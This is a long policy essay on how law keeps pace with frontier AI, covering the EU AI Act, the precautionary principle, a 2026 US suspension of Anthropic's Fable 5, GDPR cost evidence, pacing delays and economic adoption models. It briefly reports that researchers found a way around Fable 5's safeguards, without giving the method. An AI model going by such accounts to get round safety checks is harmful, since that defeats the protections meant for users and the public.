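| June 2023 | The European Parliament votes for separate duties on "foundation models", the large models behind products such as ChatGPT |
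| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on duties for all general-purpose models and further ones for models with systemic risk |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |

The Council had been arguing about general-purpose systems for a year before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT did not take legislators by surprise. The Commission could also have anticipated such systems, because OpenAI had described GPT-3, a model that could write, translate and answer questions, in May 2020, almost 11 months before the Commission published its proposal.

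After GPT-3's release, the EU took about 18 months to add general-purpose systems to a draft of the AI Act and 32 months to turn that draft into law, with another 24 months before the Commission could enforce the new duties. The starting point is debatable, since few people in 2020 knew how widely such models would spread. But nearly a third of the total was a waiting period that legislators wrote into the Act to give companies and officials time to prepare.

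The negotiators spent much of the middle period disagreeing. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and wanted companies to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. A quicker procedure would not have helped the negotiators work out who was right. A quick vote in 2021 would have been worse for governing long-term risks, because the Act would have had no rules for the models that now worry the EU most.

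### The trouble with "future-proof" rules

Thibault Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, thinks the EU drew the wrong lesson from this. Officials still hope to write rules that won't need to change when technology does. Schrepel argues that people can make a coat waterproof because water always behaves the same way, but AI systems keep developing abilities that nobody predicted.

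Schrepel checked eight EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024 for 14 signs of adaptability. About three-quarters of the laws require officials to collect data on their effects, but only the Digital Services Act requires monitoring in real time, and only for the largest platforms. Six of the laws contain phrases such as "where appropriate" that make reviews optional. In all eight, only the Commission can start a revision. The AI Act lists technological breakthroughs as a reason to revise it, but doesn't require the Commission to propose changes when one occurs.

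Schrepel would leave basic principles in the main law and move technical details, such as computing thresholds, into measures that officials can revise quickly. Companies would continuously send regulators machine-readable reports. National authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups could force a review once AI passed a set threshold, and regulators in different fields would share what they learned.

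The AI Act is already more adaptable than Schrepel acknowledges. The Commission can change the threshold of 10²⁵ operations without a new Act, though Parliament and the Council can object. Article 7 also lets the Commission remove a use from the Act's high-risk list if the use no longer poses a significant risk and overall protection does not fall, although Schrepel writes that the Commission can only add uses.

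GPT-3 was already in use when the Commission drafted the AI Act, so the Commission needed to recognise the model's importance rather than predict it. Schrepel, however, treats the late addition of a chapter on general-purpose models as proof that nobody can predict AI. The timing makes Schrepel's proposal for better monitoring more persuasive than the argument against prediction.

Adaptable rules can also get weaker. The AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules on high-risk systems, became law about eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025, which is fast for the EU. Frequent revision gives companies repeated chances to lobby for weaker requirements, and they can usually afford to do so each time.

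### What the race metaphor hides

*Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) separates four problems that writers lump together when they describe law as "falling behind" technology, as if the two were in a race. The paper found this image in writing about railways, in vitro fertilisation, computers and the internet, with little explanation of why it fitted. The four problems need different remedies when they arise with AI.

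| Legal problem | Example from AI | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| New conduct needs a rule of its own | A model gives expert help with a biological weapon | A new statute |
| Nobody knows how an existing rule applies | The EU's exemption for research might cover OpenAI's agents, which were still in testing | Official guidance or a court ruling |
| A rule covers too much or too little | The states' definitions of a critical safety incident may miss the Hugging Face break-in | An amendment |
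| The reason for a rule has disappeared | A law requires people to check every decision, but AI makes too many for them to check | Repeal or replacement |

Only the first of the four calls for a whole new law, and many technical advances cause none of them. Bennett Moses gives the example of the electric can opener, which is quicker than the manual kind but never needed a statute. Similarly, a model that can do a week's debugging instead of a day's may raise no new legal question, even if it is a large advance on METR's chart. Legislators need to notice only the doublings that let people, or AI systems, do something the law hasn't dealt with.

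Bennett Moses is also sceptical of "technology-neutral" drafting, which avoids naming any particular technology so that a statute still works when technology changes. Careful wording can treat existing technologies fairly but can't guarantee a sensible result for later ones. Bennett Moses would rely on agencies, courts and law reform bodies to keep the whole legal system up to date.

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology at Harvard, makes a deeper objection to the metaphor, arguing that law helps shape a technology from the start, so the technology never exists before law affects it. In 1980, for example, the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a genetically modified bacterium, which gave investors a reason to fund the young biotechnology industry.

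AI companies also developed under laws that long predate AI. Trade secrecy law lets them withhold evidence about their models, and limited liability means that their shareholders can lose only what they invested, however much damage a model does. Both make catastrophic risks harder to govern, so Jasanoff's point gives little support for relying on existing law. But it does mean that governments could influence AI by changing company law or trade secrecy law, without first agreeing on a definition of a frontier model.

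The general standards that Dickinson favours, such as reasonable care, are the best evidence that law can keep up with AI, because they need no amendment when a new model appears. California used general laws to sue OpenAI about four months after the break-in at Hugging Face. That was far quicker than any AI statute, and only slightly longer than the time horizon takes to double.

However, the delay has partly moved to the courts. Until a judge rules, OpenAI and its competitors can only guess what those laws require of them when they test a dangerous model. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, employees had to guess for 35 years. General standards cover new conduct quickly but give people little advance guidance on what to do. That uncertainty is tolerable when the harm is a faulty loan decision, but much less so when one developer's wrong guess could kill many people.

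### The shutdown of June 2026

Presidents can act faster than courts or legislatures. On 2 June 2026, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were "covered frontier models". Their developers could then give the government access to them for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. It also left out biology, so a model that could help design a virus but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

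Ten days later the Commerce Department used a much stronger power, export control. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from two models. Fable 5 was on general release, and Mythos 5 was a related model with restricted access. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

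Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government had apparently learned of it. Anthropic said the method had exposed only minor, already known software flaws that other companies' models could also find. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. A White House official told Politico that the government had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and officials never published their evidence, so outsiders can't tell who was right. If Anthropic was right, the order removed two models but left other companies' models that posed the same danger.

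Fortune (2026) reported that the department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again in late June. The department lifted the controls soon afterwards, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future models. DW reports that the department could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

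A government that can switch off a leading model in one evening does not have to lag behind AI. But it could act that quickly only because Congress had long before gone through the slow process of giving officials broad export-control powers. People had also already debated, without chatbots in mind, how officials should use those powers.

Acting this quickly had drawbacks. The government's letter to Anthropic gave no specific details of the danger, so the company could not easily fix it or contest the order, and other developers could not learn what would get their own models withdrawn. Customers lost a product without warning. Anthropic thinks that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all releases of new frontier models. Four days before the shutdown, Heath (2026) warned in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the executive order relied on broad discretion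 and bypassed ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a public description of the flaw could have helped attackers, but the rules themselves need not be secret. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export controls on encryption long used published limits, such as key length, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. A company could work out whether it needed permission without learning how officials broke codes. For frontier models, the government could publish which kinds of automated hacking trigger a review and keep the test itself secret. According to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered and whether companies could share them with foreign governments.

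The Atlantic Council wants Congress to write limits on this power into law. Officials would have to publish their criteria, give advance notice and let companies appeal. Before suspending a widely used model in an emergency, they would have to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless they renewed it with new evidence.

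Most of this would cause little delay. The expiry date would not have shortened the June shutdown, which lasted only 19 days, but it would keep a future one from continuing by default. The requirement of ongoing harm is a bigger problem, because if a model could help someone start an epidemic, officials would have to wait until people were falling ill before they could act. Congress could instead let them act on a written finding of credible and imminent danger, have a judge review the classified evidence within days, and require a public explanation once the developer had fixed the flaw. Officials could still switch off a model in an evening, but they would have to justify the decision while it could still be reversed.

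## Precaution and innovation in AI law

When officials suspend an AI model as a precaution, before it has hurt anyone, they deprive people of its benefits. Lawyers have argued since the 1980s about when such losses are justified, mostly in disputes over chemicals, medicines and pollution. Those disputes produced the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying protection against serious harm. The principle is part of EU law, but American officials have been less supportive of it. In 2002 John Graham, then the White House's chief reviewer of regulations, compared the idea of a universal precautionary principle to a unicorn.

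### Weak and strong versions

Sunstein (2003) points out in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that people use the term "precautionary principle" for very different rules. Under the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This version is weak because it removes one excuse for doing nothing but leaves governments to decide what to do and how much to spend.

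Environmentalists who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 proposed a strong version of the precautionary principle, in which people should take precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and whoever proposes the activity must bear the burden of proof. Under the UN's stricter World Charter for Nature of 1982, an activity should not go ahead while its possible harmful effects are "not fully understood". Nobody fully understands a frontier model, so a similar rule for AI would stop every frontier model release. Thierer's permissionless innovation instead puts the burden of proof on the state.

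The EU's treaties mention the precautionary principle only in connection with the environment, but EU institutions have applied it more widely. In February 2000 the European Commission issued guidelines on its use that are much closer to the Rio Declaration than to the Wingspread Statement. Under the guidelines, precautions should be proportionate and consistent with earlier measures, and officials should weigh the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and revise measures as evidence comes in.

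In the most important court ruling, *Artegodan v. Commission* (2002), makers of several appetite suppressants challenged the European Commission's order to take the drugs off the market. The court held that the precautionary principle covers health and consumer safety as well as the environment, in a passage quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025). But it ruled for the companies because the Commission had lacked the power to withdraw the drugs and, in any case, had no new scientific data to justify doing so. The ruling therefore supports regulators acting on incomplete evidence, but not reversing their earlier assessment without new evidence.

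Precaution has since become part of EU rules on AI. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose models recognise the importance of the precautionary principle for systemic risks that nobody can yet fully assess.

### Sunstein's objection

In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), Sunstein calls the weak version of the precautionary principle sensible but argues that the strong version "leads in no direction at all", because every course of action, including doing nothing, carries some risk. A regulator who followed the strong version could neither approve a new drug, which might poison people, nor withhold it, because patients might die without it.

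Sunstein thinks people notice only some of the risks they face. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they are more troubled by deaths that a new product causes than by deaths it could have prevented. They also worry about dangers that come easily to mind, neglect how unlikely some of them are, and assume that nature is harmless. These habits could make people too afraid of AI. But nobody remembers an AI catastrophe, so judging danger by what comes to mind could also make them worry too little about one.

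The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* counters that the risks on the two sides are often unequal. If a country saves energy instead of drilling for oil offshore, it avoids a possible disaster and creates no comparable danger. Some AI precautions are similar. A company that protects its model against thieves puts hardly anyone at risk, so the strong principle would not be paralysing there. A ban on releasing the model is different, because the model might have saved lives.

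Sunstein would replace the precautionary principle with a narrow rule for the worst dangers, which *Laws of Fear* calls the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends paying to keep open the option of preventing harm later when the harm is irreversible and poorly understood, and taking special precautions against the worst case when the harm could be catastrophic.

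*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) gives three reasons for singling out catastrophes. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. And sometimes nobody can put a probability on the danger. Kolt also recommends planning for the worst case in that situation.

### A model that could cure and kill

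The same AI model could plausibly do great good and great harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and warns that people could use it for bioterrorism. The economics blogger Noah Smith, introducing Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, sees a substantial chance that viruses designed by AI will kill most people within a decade or two.

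Suppose a new model is very good at biology. Regulators could let the developer release it without restrictions, require a filter that blocks dangerous requests, or ban it.

| Version of the principle | Free release | Release with a filter | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Allowed, but uncertainty is no excuse for choosing it | Allowed | Allowed if it is cost-effective |
| Strong | Forbidden, because someone might make a virus | Forbidden, unless the developer proves that the filter works | Forbidden, because patients might die waiting for a cure |
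| Anti-catastrophe | Forbidden if the model could plausibly help cause an epidemic | Preferred if the filter removes most of the danger | A last resort |

A hypothetical example shows why the narrow principle favours the filter over a ban. Suppose the model would save 200,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research, the filter would reduce that to 190,000 by hindering legitimate scientists, and an engineered epidemic would kill 100 million people. The filter would save more lives than it loses if it lowered the yearly chance of an epidemic by more than 1 in 10,000 (10,000 ÷ 100 million). A ban would forgo all 200,000 lives, so it would have to lower the chance by more than 1 in 500. Nobody knows whether either measure would lower the risk that much, but a much smaller reduction would justify the filter.

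Sunstein's principle is harder to apply when either choice could lead to catastrophe. The banned model might have designed a vaccine against the next natural pandemic, so the worst outcome of a ban could also be mass death. Regulators would have to compare the probabilities of the two catastrophes or find a measure that guards against both, such as giving vetted vaccine researchers access to the unfiltered model. The advice about irreversible harm is easier to follow. Nobody can recall a model once it has been published for download, so delaying its release for a year keeps the choice open.

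In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI systems that carry out AI research. The institute, an American think tank, is unsure whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm. Fist, Khan and colleagues would restrict only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and would choose measures that have few drawbacks, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger turns out to be small. These criteria easily allow measures that give the government better information, but they rule out a general pause.

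### Does international law require precaution?

Druzin and colleagues go much further than Sunstein. They argue that international law already obliges governments to regulate AI to guard against the risk of human extinction.

One argument for applying the precautionary principle to AI is that it is meant for exactly this situation, in which many leading researchers fear a catastrophe and others don't. Vanuatu's ambassador, Robert van Lierop, argued for precaution on climate change in 1991, when he told negotiators that small islands could not wait for conclusive evidence: "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

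Next, Druzin and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle now extends beyond environmental law. They cite treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, a trade agreement that lets countries restrict food provisionally when the science is incomplete, and the *Artegodan* case. They then try to show that the principle requires governments to act, as well as permitting them to. In 2011, for example, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found that states sponsoring seabed mining must take precautions when there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Finally, they think that states' duty under human rights law to protect their people's lives includes protecting them from AI.

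Druzin and colleagues' argument is weakest where it moves from precaution in particular treaties to a general duty that covers AI. They fairly cite the authorities against them. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that the precautionary principle in general international law was still restricted to the environment. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal body found that, at least outside environmental law, the principle still lacked an "authoritative formulation". A trade panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general international law.

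The favourable rulings also have a narrower legal basis than the argument requires. The tribunal was interpreting the law of the sea, and *Artegodan* binds only EU authorities. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights cited the precautionary principle when it ruled that Romania had failed to assess an industrial danger properly. But the applicants lived beside a gold-processing plant that had already spilled cyanide, and they won under the right to private and family life. A court would have to extend this reasoning considerably to protect all of humanity from an AI system that does not yet exist.

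Even if a court accepted the duty, governments might not have to do much, because the duty is to take appropriate measures. The EU could point out that its Code of Practice already requires signatories to assess the risk of losing control of a model. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, has not accepted the authority of any of the courts that made the favourable rulings. It has ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, which protects the right to life, but American courts don't enforce it directly. The argument is therefore more useful to a government that already wants to regulate than to someone trying to force an unwilling one.

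### What a data protection law did to innovation

Sunstein's objection holds only if precautions have real costs. Some of the best evidence on the costs of technology laws comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits what companies may do with personal data. It took effect in May 2018 and applies to one-person app developers as well as to Google.

Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps, and that developers launched half as many new ones in the following quarters. The fall in launches is probably the greater loss, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, and some of those never launched would have become popular. Using an economic model, the researchers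 estimated that in the long run GDPR would reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third.

The study did not estimate the value of the privacy people gained, and some of the apps that disappeared may have been abusing personal data. It also had no good comparison group, because developers worldwide had to comply if they wanted European users.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, makes a better comparison. It measures how investment in young technology firms changed in the EU when the law took effect, then subtracts the change in the United States over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that hit both places equally, such as a worldwide fall in share prices. In an early version from 2018, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the US, and the average amount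 raised per deal fell by 39.6%. But that version covered only a few months after the law took effect, when investors may simply have been waiting to see how regulators would enforce it.

These results are a poor guide to the cost of frontier AI laws, because the GDPR did much of its damage to small firms. A legal bill of $5,000 could close an app that earns $20,000 a year. The American frontier laws impose their most extensive duties only on developers with revenue above $500 million. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for the smallest of these companies and 0.04% for one with revenue of $50 billion.

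Small firms could still suffer indirectly. Thousands of them build products on a few companies' models, so a rule that delays a model or forces its withdrawal affects every firm that relies on it, as happened when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026. Studies of compliance costs don't measure this kind of harm. The GDPR evidence is more relevant to the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, which will apply to both small and large suppliers of hiring or credit software.

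Nobody can measure what those high-risk rules cost in practice until they apply. The Commission forecast in November 2025 that simplifying its digital rules would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure covers data and cybersecurity law as well as AI.

The evidence on frontier laws is indirect so far. California's law and the EU's code already covered Anthropic when it raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering on record, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors evidently did not think these laws would cripple the company, though it might have raised more without them.

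### Bradford's false choice

The legal scholar Anu Bradford argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that strict laws are not the main reason Europe has produced so few large technology companies. American companies were far ahead long before the GDPR took effect. Bradford blames other weaknesses. A European start-up must deal with many languages and national laws, can raise less money from investors, faces harsher treatment if it goes bankrupt, and finds it harder to recruit talented people from abroad.

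This argument is a good reply to the claim that Europe could catch up by repealing its digital laws, but it doesn't show that those laws do no harm. The GDPR could have removed a third of the apps from a store even if it isn't the reason both of the big app stores are American. Bradford also accepts that timing matters. Dickinson, who is much more sceptical of regulation, cites Bradford's discussion of how badly timed rules can lock in early designs.

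Regulation can also change what companies invent. Carvão (2024), in *The Dual Imperative*, argues that containing catastrophic risks will take new technical inventions, and that companies need regulation to give them a reason to research them. A developer that must show its model is secure before releasing it will pay for better security. Carvão does not measure this effect, but aircraft makers have greatly improved their products under strict safety rules, which gives some reason to believe in it. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, likewise points out that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Still, aviation regulators had decades of crashes to learn from, and the aircraft they license change slowly.

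### What six weeks buys

For frontier models, the main drawback of precaution is likely to be delay. On 30 November 2026, for example, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first.

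The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, estimated how long dangerous capabilities would be delayed as a result. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median of two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay. The group also modelled "waiting periods", during which a company may not use a new model for research that would make later models more capable. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days.

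| Measure | Modelled median delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| Every new model waits 14 days | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Every new model waits 60 to 90 days | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |

Anthropic's six-week delay sets it back by only a few days because it delayed one training run and not its research. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the delay. The company's researchers can keep finding better training methods with the models they already have, but they lose the extra help the new model would have given them. If it would have made their research 6% faster, going without it for six weeks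 would lose them 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5 days of work. This simplifies the AI Futures Project's method but gives about the same answer.

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every model. With a 14-day wait, researchers are always using models about two weeks older than the best they have, so it makes sense that they would reach full automation about two weeks late. Later milestones are delayed by more than that because slower research also delays the models that would have sped up the next round.

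Neither figure measures how much the delay improves safety. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to security, safeguards and related work, is moving more than 100 other employees, and has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. The delay will have been useful if this work makes the next model harder to steal, even though dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time, but it adds little if Anthropic would have done the same work anyway.

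Outsiders can't easily tell which is true. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus, which listed safety measures as a risk to its competitive position. The earlier disclosure makes the announcement less newsworthy but more believable, because a false statement in a prospectus could bring lawsuits.

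Patients probably lose less than six weeks of medical progress from the delay, because existing models remain available. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that these models could drive years of innovation even if frontier development stopped. The loss is not zero, however. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

### Rivals at home and in China

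Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. When one slows down, the others may not. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that in August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, while Meta sped up. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, adds that since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has let the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

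Former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of one-off decisions to slow down. A law could provide this by making every American developer wait the same length of time, so that none would fall behind another, but it would not bind developers in China.

Rodriguez reports in *China's AI runs on American chips* that David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, thinks the US is only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". A real six-week halt would use up about a fifth of a six-and-a-half-month lead. But if Anthropic's delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, it can't shrink the US lead in those capabilities by much either. People can't consistently dismiss the delay as trivial and also warn that it lets China catch up.

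Longer delays might shrink the American lead over China less than they seem to, because Chinese companies learn from American ones, partly through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't follow American work. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change.

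This reasoning depends on distillation continuing to work. Anthropic says that early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data such companies collect by 90% to 99%. If that lasts, China will fall further behind, but its progress will no longer slow when America's does. Each month of American delay would then shorten the lead by a month, though the lead would be longer to begin with.

The US may never feel far enough ahead in AI to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Qian thinks much of the anxiety about falling behind comes from treating China's ambitions as things it has already achieved.

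How much the American lead over China matters depends on how long a delay would need to be. In the AI Futures Project's model, a 60-to-90-day waiting period postpones the automation of AI research by about two months. The US could delay that long without losing its lead, even if China didn't slow down at all. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. No estimate of the American lead is close to that long, so if Lifland is right, the US would need an agreement with China as well as its own law.

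## Economic models of acting early and waiting

How long a delay should last depends on what people learn during it and whether they can still undo a mistake afterwards. Economists have built models that include both factors explicitly. Their recommendations about AI differ, mostly because they make different assumptions about how people discover harm and whether people can stop using a system after discovering it.

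### The value of keeping a choice open

The basic idea comes from environmental economics. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers development that nobody can reverse, such as building on wild land. Land left wild this year can still be built on next year, so if people will know more by then, the case for postponing is stronger than today's best estimates suggest. Economists call this extra value of waiting quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

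Suppose a government must decide whether a company may publish a model for anyone to download. The model would bring $10 billion of benefits in its first year. After that it would be worth another $100 billion if it is safe, or cost $200 billion if it is dangerous, and there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous.

| Choice | Calculation, in billions of dollars | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 + 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 | 50 |
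| Wait a year, learn nothing, then publish | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 | 40 |
| Wait a year, learn the truth, publish only if safe | 0.8 × 100 | 80 |
| Release now on the company's own servers, learn the truth, withdraw if dangerous | 10 + 0.8 × 100 | 90 |

An ordinary cost-benefit test would approve publishing now, because the expected value is positive. But waiting to learn whether the model is dangerous is worth $30 billion more than publishing now. The quasi-option value, which is the difference between the value of waiting with the information and without it, is $40 billion. If the company can withdraw the model, and a dangerous model does no damage in its first year, waiting loses its advantage.

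Regulation can also be hard to reverse. A company that has paid for equipment to meet a rule doesn't get the money back when legislators repeal the rule. That unrecoverable cost is a reason to delay the rule, which is close to Rinehart's argument for waiting, while irreversible harm is a reason to impose it early. Which reason is stronger depends on whether the rule or the harm would be harder to undo.

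### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for slow adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) applied this reasoning to a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Each sector uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses. If this disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. Schools, for instance, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning. The damage is proportional to the technology's quality, because people misuse the same abilities that make it productive.

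At the start, nobody knows whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives at a constant average rate, so each year without a disaster is evidence that none is coming. Suppose people initially think there is a 20% chance that one is coming, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that it would take ten years to arrive on average. The odds then fall by about a tenth with each year that passes without a disaster. After ten such years they are 0.25 × e⁻¹, or 0.092, which is a probability of about 8%.

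A sector should adopt the new technology when

a × QN − QO > m × r × h × [QO/(d − gO) − (a − D) × QN/(d − gN)]

The symbols mean the following:

- QN and QO are the quality of the new and old technologies, and gN and gO are their growth rates.
- a is the new technology's advantage in that sector.
- m is the current belief in disaster, and r is the rate at which a real disaster would arrive.
- h is the chance that the sector gets locked in.
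- D is the damage per unit of the new technology's quality.
- d is the discount rate, which sets how much less people value the future than the present.

The left side is the sector's gain this year from switching, and the right side is its expected loss this year from a disaster.

Suppose that QN is 1.2, QO is 1, a is 1, D is 2, r is 0.1, h is 0.5, d is 5% and gO is 1%. The sector then gains 0.2 a year by switching. If the new technology improves by 3% a year, a sector that gets locked in loses the old technology's output, worth 1/0.04 = 25. It also suffers damage that exceeds the new technology's output by 1.2/0.02 = 60. Multiplying the total of 85 by r and h gives 4.25, so the sector should adopt once m falls below 0.2/4.25, or about 0.047.

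| | New technology improves 3% a year | New technology improves 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if locked in | 85 | 145 |
| Adopt when belief in disaster falls below | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| Wait from a belief of 20%, with qualities held fixed | 16 years | 22 years |
| Wait if both technologies keep improving | 9 years | 12 years |

The model's most surprising result is that a faster-growing technology should be adopted later. The damage grows with the technology, so a sector locked into using it would suffer more each year. Most of the benefit also lies far in the future, so missing a few early years sacrifices comparatively little. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, the best level of adoption falls to zero.

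Using their own illustrative figures, Acemoglu and Lensman found that full adoption should take about 40 years for a technology growing 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years for one growing 3.8%. Adoption would start slowly and speed up only once people were fairly sure no disaster was coming.

These results depend on the damage exceeding the benefits and growing at the same rate. That seems plausible for cyberattacks, since a model that is better at finding software flaws is also better at exploiting them. It is less plausible for biased hiring, which may become easier to correct as models improve. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that faster adoption could be best if regulation could prevent misuse.

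### Why one tax does not fit every sector

Companies will adopt too early if they bear only part of the damage. Suppose a company in the 3% example bears damage of 1.2 per unit of quality instead of 2. Its loss from getting locked in is then 37 instead of 85, so it adopts when the believed probability of disaster falls below about 11%, which takes 7 years instead of 16.

A tax on using the technology could correct this. The tax should equal the expected damage that the company ignores, which is about 0.11 a year at the point when society should adopt. The company's own expected loss at that point is about 0.09, so the tax and the loss together cancel out the gain of 0.2. The tax should be higher where lock-in is more likely and where companies ignore more of the damage.

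A uniform tax can delay adoption everywhere, but it can't change which sectors adopt first. The companies that risk the smallest losses will still go first, even if their sector could do the most harm to everyone else. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of a social media platform that profits from disinformation while democracy suffers. A uniform tax can therefore produce the best outcome only if companies risk the largest losses in the same sectors that could harm society most.

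If officials can't set a different tax for each sector, they can ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a fixed date and let the other sectors decide whether to use it. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox. They prove that some version of it is better than no regulation when sectors differ only in their damages. They also find that it generally works best alongside a uniform tax.

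This is an argument for regulating AI by use, as Wang and colleagues recommend, with stricter rules for uses that are harder to reverse. But the argument covers only harm that begins when a sector adopts AI, so neither the tax nor the ban would have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing.

### Harms that show up only in use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans calls this "lab learning". Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher had made a similar assumption about wild land. The assumption suits medicines and building materials, which people can test before selling, but it suits AI less well when the harm depends on how people behave. For example, a chatbot might discourage students at first by making their assignments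 pointless, then help them by teaching each one individually. A short trial could miss the later benefit.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models harm that people can discover only through use. In each of two periods, the regulator chooses how much of the economy adopts AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. Suppose the regulator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is harmful. If half the economy adopts AI and no harm is discovered, that estimate falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%. If nobody adopts it, the estimate stays at 20% however long the regulator waits.

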